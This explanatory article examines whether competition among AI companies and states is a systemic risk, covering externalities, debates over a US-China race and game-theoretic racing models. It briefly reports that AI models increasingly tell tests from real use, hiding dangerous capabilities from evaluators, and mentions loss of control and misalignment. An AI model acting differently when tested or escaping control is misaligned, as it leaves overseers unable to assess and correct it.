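# The AI race as a systemic risk: state rivalry, market competition and missing governance

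## What does it mean to call the AI race a systemic risk?

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build or deploy more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. It centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run them. Companies hope to gain customers and investment, and governments hope to gain economic and military strength. Some researchers argue that the competition is itself a danger, whatever the merits of the companies and countries in it. They call it a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from how the parts of a system interact rather than from one part failing alone.

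Most of the argument rests on two ideas from economics. One is the externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so whoever acts doesn't take it into account. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured the people in the car, as well as pedestrians and other drivers who had bought nothing from Volkswagen.

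A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. In a common textbook version, each party gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party gain by refusing given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore also covers a company in the AI race that would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but does not trust them.

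Collective action problems can benefit outsiders. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, but their customers pay less because of it. The worry about AI is that both ideas apply, so that the competitors end up worse off and the public bears much of the harm.

### The claim of 2019

The claim that the AI race is a systemic risk appears in one sentence of *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019), a short paper whose main case is climate change and food supply. The paper observes that safety precautions and ethics suffer when companies race each other, and suffer more when countries do, and concludes that the race is "therefore itself a systemic risk". It attributes this risk to AI's interaction with global politics and with a competitive market economy that lacks sufficient governance for AI ethics.

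The sentence is part of a broader criticism of writing on AI ethics, which the four authors thought mostly took an "agency" approach: find the actor responsible for a harm, then correct that actor's product or hold the actor to account. For example, Google adjusted its search algorithm after it showed racial bias. The four authors want this kind of accountability, backed by law, but they doubt that it reaches every harm. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the public and regulators concentrated on the illegal sharing of personal data, where someone had plainly broken a rule. No one had plainly broken a rule by using AI to target political messages at individual voters, and anyone could still do it.

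A "structural" approach starts from the situation people are in. In one of the paper's examples, reviewers worried about publishing a study which indicated that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease, because it might lead people to take more antibiotics and so increase resistance. Nobody involved behaved unethically. In another example, which is invented, an AI platform forecasts that maize yields will fall by 20% within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Growers hoard, prices jump, and people who were already short of food go hungry, although the platform worked as designed.

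The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect what people do with the technology. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as their builders intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak of a war that few had set out to start.

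The perspectives differ in practice over whether the danger would have shrunk much if one person or firm had acted differently. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents or misuse expects that it would, and so looks for ways to make engineers more careful or to stop malicious users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk would hardly change. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where one may learn more by asking how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

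Zwetsloot and Dafoe's modern example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped, but career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

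The prospect of powerful AI makes competition look like a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything, and such a contest in turn affects how carefully companies and states build AI.

None of this proves that the race is a systemic risk, and Schim van der Loeff and colleagues do not try to prove it. They offer no model of a race and no evidence about how AI developers behave. For the sentence itself they cite a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, which deals only with competition between companies. For rivalry between countries they rely on a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which they cite one sentence earlier. Askell and colleagues also describe their work as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that this assumption may not be true. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues drop that condition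 and extend the claim from firms to states. Their statement may well be right, but the 2019 paper does not supply the argument it needs.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the phrase for at least three different things.

The oldest use of "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to failure that spreads. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace its history through the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off others across the financial system. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz described the process in more detail, as one event that starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. For example, a bank fails, the banks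 that lent to it cannot pay their own debts, and the losses spread to their lenders in turn.

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues instead use "systemic risk" to mean harm that comes from how incentives are arranged. This harm can occur without any failure spreading from one company to the next, or any failure at all, because even developers that are working as they should can be in a situation that rewards haste.

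Both uses of the term start from the idea of a negative externality. In a 2009 paper for the G20, the IMF and two other international financial bodies defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that could have serious consequences for the real economy, and they treated negative externalities as fundamental to the definition. A bank that takes a large gamble, for example, puts others at risk as well as itself. In finance the externality usually comes with a chain reaction, but the argument about the AI race requires only the externality.

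The third use is legal. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice from July 2025, which helps companies comply with the Act, specifies four such risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. All four concern what a model might do or help someone to do.

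In the EU's sense, a systemic risk comes from a model's capabilities, so the race cannot be one, although it may bring models that carry such risks to market sooner. Hacker and colleagues object to this definition on related grounds. They point out that decades of research on finance looked at how components interact, not at the properties of single components. Their own framework is broader, but it does not cover the race either. Its four levels, from the failure of one widely used model to the embedding of AI in institutions such as courts and banks, all concern systems already in use. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts the EU definition and sorts the risks found in 86 academic papers into 13 categories. It lists arms races under "security" but has no category for competition between companies, which it mentions as a pressure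 that may lead companies or governments to neglect safety.

The argument about the AI race therefore depends on the sense of "systemic risk" that concerns incentives. Readers who associate the term with the 2008 financial crisis will look for a cascade of failures, and the absence of one would not count against the argument. But the argument lacks the precision of financial regulation, where supervisors have relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

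It is also unclear what "itself" adds in the 2019 sentence. Two surveys list competition as a separate risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists both "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which the 2019 claim combines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts who could revise their scores after reading one another's comments, also has an entry for competitive dynamics. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the race among "risk amplifiers", which make other dangers worse, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise treats race dynamics as raising the chances of every kind of risk.

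It seems better to treat the AI race as an amplifier of other risks than as a separate risk. One expert in the 2026 survey reported changing scores because severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", such as cutting corners on safety or deploying under pressure. This is a reason to take the race seriously as a cause, but listing it beside the disasters it might cause would count the same disasters twice.

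### The argument in five steps

Written out, the case goes like this:

1. Advanced AI brings commercial and strategic advantage, and more of it to those who get there early.
2. Speed competes with care. Time and money that a developer spends on testing and safeguards could have gone into getting ahead.
3. Much of the harm from a careless release falls on people other than the developer.
4. No rule binds all the competitors at once.
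5. So each competitor takes more risk than all of them would choose if they could decide together.

The conclusion depends heavily on the advantage of being early. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues note that some scholars think latecomers often do better. If that holds for AI, companies have much less reason to hurry. The premise about speed and care can hold even if some safety work makes a product better or quicker to build. It requires only that the last dollar spent on safety adds less speed than it would if spent elsewhere.

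In small cases, the harm clearly falls on others. A biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial hurts defendants rather than the court that bought it. But a disaster big enough to hit most of the population would also hit the developer and its customers, so the developer has a selfish reason to avoid it. Askell and colleagues expect that companies might still give such a disaster too little weight. Future generations cannot sue, and no company or insurer could pay for all the damage.

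AI differs from an industry such as pharmaceuticals because it has no common rule. Drug companies also gain from being early, but regulation and liability keep safety above a certain floor. Microsoft, in a transparency report quoted in *Unmitigated?*, wrote that "the pace of AI development has outstripped the evolution of governance frameworks". A national government can in principle catch up, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that countries have no overarching legitimate authority that could put even an ideal set of rules into effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point. International rivalry may also weaken domestic rules, since according to the paper, critics of domestic regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

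*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reaches a conclusion very close to the fifth step. It argues that taking part in a race may serve each participant's short-term interests while leaving humanity worse off, and compares this to the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. None of the five steps requires malice or incompetence, but the steps also don't establish how large the danger is. "More risk than all would choose" could mean a slightly higher rate of embarrassing product failures. The argument supports large-scale harm, and so a systemic risk, only if advanced AI can do great damage when its makers are careless. That is a claim about the technology and needs separate evidence.

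### Is "structural" too vague?

Critics of the vocabulary fairly complain that almost any danger from AI can count as structural if structural causes lie behind both the Uber crash, which looks like an accident, and the spread of models that someone later misuses. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) says he thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI, by which he mainly means the risk of human extinction, is structural in the way climate change is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks more narrowly, as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The paper still describes this category as much bigger than misuse or misalignment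 (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions), and says each risk in it often needs its own approach. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

There is also a dispute about blame. Krueger dislikes the word "accident" because he thinks it excuses developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, replying under Krueger's post, thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. The structural view still allows for individual blame, since an engineer who switches off a brake under heavy pressure can be at fault for doing so.

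In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone respond to the charge of vagueness by largely dropping structural risk as a category. They write that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. They grant that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. In a later comment under the post, Clarke called the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

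This is a good reply, though it weakens the 2019 claim somewhat. In Clarke and Whittlestone's reading, the race is one cause among several rather than a separate kind of danger. How important it is depends on evidence about, for instance, whether developers test less when a rival is close behind, or whether the danger would fall much if one leading company stopped and the others carried on.

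## Is there really a race, and who is in it?

The argument that the AI race is a systemic risk assumes there is a race, which a fair number of people who study the subject doubt. The term "the AI race" also covers several contests. The historian Niall Ferguson, as The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports, counts two arms races, one among a small number of companies and one between the United States and China. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes two, but its second is between armed forces. These three contests are worth separating because the contestants want different things and critics object to some more than others.

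### Companies

Hardly anyone disputes that companies compete for customers, investment and researchers. The leading American developers also all want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that these companies were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in building it. Chinese developers spend much less. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised a total of about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing.

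So far, no one has held the lead for long. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the website Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the top developers as changing places on the leaderboards every month. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the finished model and run it. OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead for less time than one might have expected. This is one case, chosen because it was striking, and it doesn't show how far open-weight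 models usually trail the best closed ones.

Whether one company can win the race outright depends on what happens once AI can do AI research. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to press reports quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The monthly reshuffling that Arbel and Tokson saw in May 2026 shows that no company had yet pulled away, but it does not refute the prediction, which concerns later models.

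### The United States and China

On 23 July 2025 the US government published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", which opens by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and enjoy wide economic and military benefits. To win, the government proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for its own use. The former diplomat Max Scott counts more than 90 policy actions in the plan (*Beyond the Space Race*).

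This contest has no obvious equivalent of landing on the moon, although the plan compares it to the space race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would have won when "the world runs on the American technology stack". That describes market share, which a country can later lose. According to Transformer, senior officials under President Biden worried instead that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Some of Sacks's colleagues saw imminent AGI as a distraction. American officials have therefore called two rather different contests by the same name, and they kept the name when the aim changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that President Trump was still proclaiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

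China's government wants to be strong in AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030, and Amadori and colleagues report a later announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. But it is much less clear that the government wants to reach AGI before the Americans do. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". Transformer points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a specific goal. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

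A government that was racing to build AGI might not announce it, so how China uses its chips is better evidence of its intentions than its public plans. A state-led attempt at AGI by the American method would need an enormous amount of compute in one place, and Transformer found no concerted effort to bring it together. However, the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will require a body that can act in the physical world rather than ever larger language models.

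*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three authors, denies that anyone was in a race to AGI at the time of its publication. These sources are less independent than they seem. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is also an author of the article in The Wire China. The conclusion fits what is publicly known, but much of it rests on a few people's interpretation of Chinese policy.

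### Armed forces

Armed forces compete to use AI sooner and better than their opponents. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and ordered its integration into various systems. Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can pick out and destroy a target without explicit human permission. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending could soon challenge the assumption that only the United States and China matter in the AI race.

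US military spending plans for AI look less like an arms race. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, fast growth from a small base. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, one guest estimated that AI makes up about 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisation whose culture can absorb the technology. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, rejected the term "arms race", arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.

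Military AI competition normally has no finish line, since each side can always improve. A commentary from the Australian Lowy Institute notes that during the Second World War it mattered enormously who got the nuclear bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. By this comparison, whether military AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. Observers can count planes and missiles, but their estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

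### The case against a race

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of an AI race with China is mistaken. Their main objection is that AI competition, unlike a race, has no end. A military advantage from AI would be temporary, as such advantages have usually been, because countries copy weapons when they can. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's capacity for AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They write that anyone who wants that should say so openly instead of talking about winning a race.

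They also argue that racing ahead helps the competitors. Researchers publish their methods and change employers. A company can train its own model on the outputs of someone else's, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Spies can steal unpublished work. Rivals learn something even from a model whose methods are kept secret. After o1's release, they knew that reasoning models worked and where to put their effort. Customers also switch easily between models, and AI products have few network effects, meaning they gain little value from having more users.

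Leaks do not close every gap. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson raise both examples but reply that AI advances spread through papers, online access and people. This is true of algorithms but not of compute, which depends on those same lithography machines. A rival who knows how to build a model may still lack the chips to train it or to run it for millions of users.

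The most serious difficulty for Arbel and Tokson's view is that AI might improve itself. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that it can disarm everyone else. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would require exponential growth, but technologies normally run into diminishing returns, and AI runs into shortages of hardware and electricity.

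If two developers' systems both double in research ability every four months and one is eight months behind, the laggard will have a quarter of the leader's ability for as long as that pace lasts. With diminishing returns, the laggard gradually catches up. The leader's relative advantage grows only if the doubling gets faster, which is roughly what the dominance doctrine predicts. Under steady exponential growth, the dispute is therefore about whether a fixed multiple is enough to overpower a nuclear-armed state, and nobody has the evidence to settle that.

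Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is narrower. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he sees only one side telling the story in its strong form. But in The Wire China, he and Loke describe American companies as racing each other to AGI, with Chinese AGI as their justification. He also finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His objection rests on what China was doing when he wrote, which could change without any announcement.

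The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the premise for a different reason. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to earlier general-purpose ones, and expect its effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it, such as a code editor, and from people adopting those products and adapting to them. There is a large gap between models and products, and a model's test scores do not show whether a product is useful. If that is right, a lead of a few months in models matters much less than it seems to, because adoption takes far longer.

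Leaving military uses aside, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents resemble accidents in nuclear power more than they resemble nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons, but there was no such race in nuclear power. People near the plants bore the consequences of poor safety, and there was a strong backlash in many countries. The comparison works for a faulty product that harms its users, but less well for a model that helps someone on another continent make a pathogen, because the victims have no say over the developer's safety measures.

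Even a normal technology can be the object of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that politicians who think superintelligence is a fantasy will still want to stay ahead in an important technology during a tense rivalry, and will support some of the same measures as politicians who believe in superintelligence.

### What is left if the critics are right

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of actually having one, and of somebody winning it. The critics' arguments affect these three dangers differently. If there is no finish line, nobody can win for good, so there is much less reason to fear that a single state or company will gain permanent dominance. The danger of an actual race also shrinks, at least between governments. The danger of race rhetoric remains, and may be greater if the rhetoric is false, since countries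 would then be taking risks for a prize that does not exist.

Of the five steps in the case for systemic risk, only the first, that being early brings an advantage, depends much on this dispute. Even a temporary advantage is enough for that step, because a company that is four months ahead can sell the better product during that time and may need those sales to pay for its next model. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they don't think it justifies giving up normal regulation. The other premises, that speed competes with care, that outsiders bear much of the harm and that no common rule binds everyone, don't depend on there being a finish line. The argument is therefore strongest for the companies, since the critics mostly accept that they are racing. It is weaker for the United States and China, where it rests on an ordinary rivalry that could turn into something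 worse.

Arbel and Tokson fear that policymakers will create an AI race by treating AI as one, as each country takes the other's investment for a sign of hostile intent. CNAS warned in 2021 that even if fears of an arms race were overblown, a state that believed in one might cut short its testing of military systems and field unsafe ones. Hegseth has since said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. This is the kind of reasoning CNAS warned about, and it does not depend on what China is actually doing. However, his remark is a statement of policy and does not show that safety has declined.

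Some of those who talk about the race may not believe in it either. According to Transformer, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models would let China take the lead. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and Transformer allows that some people who tell this story have legitimate concerns, but opposition to a law has the same effect whether or not it is sincere.

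The rhetoric also harms countries outside the contest. An essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that it makes other states' interest in AI look like choosing sides, when they need to understand how their economies have changed. In China, it can undercut people who want caution. The technology policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan of July 2025 came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

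## Why would competing companies run risks that none of them wants?

In most industries, companies have commercial reasons to make safe products. Customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, and accidents damage a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to respond to the same incentives. They think a company that was certain to be first with a new kind of system would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. But they suspect that these incentives are weaker for AI than for other products, and that competition weakens them further.

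### Why safety may pay less in AI

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. People who use an AI model cannot easily judge its safety, much as airline passengers cannot judge the software that helps fly the plane. They could wait and see which models cause accidents, but some accidents may be irreversible. Even the developer may not know how safe its model is, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A company can therefore be overconfident and unintentionally invest too little in safety. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

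Lawsuits work badly when nobody can show who caused the harm. A developer trains the model, another company builds an application on it, a third deploys the application and a fourth party uses it. Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with this, partly because outsiders rarely have full information about how the developer managed the risks. Some harms, such as people losing trust in what they read online, are also too diffuse to attribute to any single company. Other harms are externalities, such as the harm to people whose faces appear in sexual images made without their consent.

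Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Askell and colleagues fear that national rules could lead governments to compete for companies instead of making the companies more careful. Rapid progress makes the problem worse. If a single breakthrough put one company ten years ahead of everyone else in cyber attack and defence, it would have little reason to care what customers thought of its product, and a court could act only after the damage was done.

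Microsoft argued that facial recognition could help people violate privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing these risks. A company in this position may want its product to be hard to misuse. But if it isn't liable for misuse and its competitors don't pay for safeguards, the safeguards may cost it more than they bring in.

Competition gives companies another reason to save on safety. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If one company moves money from testing to faster development, it can expect to finish higher in the race and its rivals can expect to finish lower, so they have reason to make the same cut. Once they have all done so, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but all their systems are riskier. In the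 extreme case, they could keep cutting until even the winner barely gains from winning.

Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it to reach this result. The assumption gives them something like a worst case, since the other motives of people in these companies mostly favour caution. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a manager who expects competitors to be ruthless has less reason to hold back.

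### When a company would hold back

Whether a company should be careful depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In an invented example, two companies can each take care or rush. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both rush, each gets 4. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the careful company gets 0.

If p is the probability that the other company will take care, then taking care is worth 10p on average and rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Taking care is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each company thinks the other is 50% likely to take care, both will rush and get 4, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both took care.

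Askell and colleagues derive five factors from a comparison of this kind. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

- it has more trust that the others will cooperate;
- it gains more when everyone cooperates;
- it loses less if it cooperates alone;
- it gains less from rushing while others are careful;
- it expects a worse result if everyone rushes.

In the example, raising the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 2 lowers the trust needed from two-thirds to one-half. But if the payoff for rushing alone were 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough, because a company would do better by rushing even if it knew its rival would be careful.

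Trust and incentives also affect each other. Evidence that one company is being careful makes care more attractive to the next, and evidence of a broken promise makes it less attractive. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate more easily because they can reward cooperation and punish its absence. Very rapid progress would remove much of this advantage by leaving fewer chances to respond. Closely matched rivals also find it harder to cooperate, since a small cut in safety may be enough to change who is ahead.

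The two-choice game leaves out some practical difficulties. Companies may neglect safety without having decided to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word. Companies can also be careful to different degrees, so explaining how much safety they would give up requires a model that includes those degrees.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a number μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works well with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

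A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

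1. The team's chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. If capabilities vary widely, so that μ is large, a small change in score rarely changes who wins.
2. Winning is better than letting a rival win by s × e, since the AI works with probability s in either case and the team loses e if it belongs to someone else. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
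4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n × e). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two, so it has less to lose by taking a risk, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

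Because all the teams cut safety equally, none is more likely to win than if all had chosen complete safety. With two teams and e = 1, each team's expected payoff is half what it would be under complete safety, and with five teams it is a fifth. They would all benefit from agreeing to be careful, but each could then do better by breaking the agreement.

Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 1/2, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk for five teams drops from 80% to 60%. Risk also falls when capability matters more than recklessness. With μ = 5 and e = 1, even five teams choose complete safety, because skimping on precautions rarely changes the result.

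In the model, the risk also depends on what the teams know about capability. Surprisingly, it is always lowest when no team knows even its own. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team can overtake it by taking a bigger risk. With μ = 1 and e = 1, moving from no knowledge to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. The increase is the same if each team learns only its own capability. For larger values of μ, public and private knowledge carry different risks, and at high enmity public knowledge is more dangerous.

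AI companies are not ignorant in this way. Judging by the leaderboards that Arbel and Tokson described, on which the top developers changed places every month, their situation is closer to the dangerous version, in which teams know where they stand and the gaps are small. Secrecy would not necessarily make the companies more careful in practice, however. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can make it harder to build trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they have no agreement for secrecy to undermine.

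The 2013 model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the outcome, which critics of the race idea deny. Its probabilities follow from numbers chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured μ or e for real companies. But the model shows that companies that understand the danger and act rationally can still end up with a risk they would all prefer to avoid.

### The prize and the shared danger

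Gan uses a more detailed model to separate two reasons companies might go faster than they would collectively choose. One is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a head start improves a company's chances of winning. The other is the hazard externality, the danger that a company's speed creates for the other companies.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides what share of its compute to put into making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe, meaning that any one of the companies loses control of AI, destroys what all three stood to gain.

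Going slower lowers the danger by giving safety research more time, but it also raises the danger because the companies spend longer with each dangerous AI model. In the main version of the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period. When the companies race at the assumed full speed, this value is 8.3%, meaning that the total hazard falls by 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, delaying the whole industry by one month lowers it to about 73%.

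Even so, none of the companies wants to wait. A one-month lead raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 35%. In the model, the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a company's business, so this adds about 2.5% to the company's expected value. Getting paid a month sooner adds another 0.25%. The company therefore speeds up until the extra danger to itself reaches 2.75%. Because the same danger threatens all three companies, the total harm is three times as large, about 8.3%.

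A common rule that slows all the companies equally gives nobody a lead. Another month of delay then costs the industry only the 0.25% for being paid later, and the companies would agree to wait as long as the month lowered the hazard by more than that. Gan calculates what would happen under different conditions. (The 37 months in the second row comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival times.)

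| Conditions in the model | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for the prize but count all the harm their speed does | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
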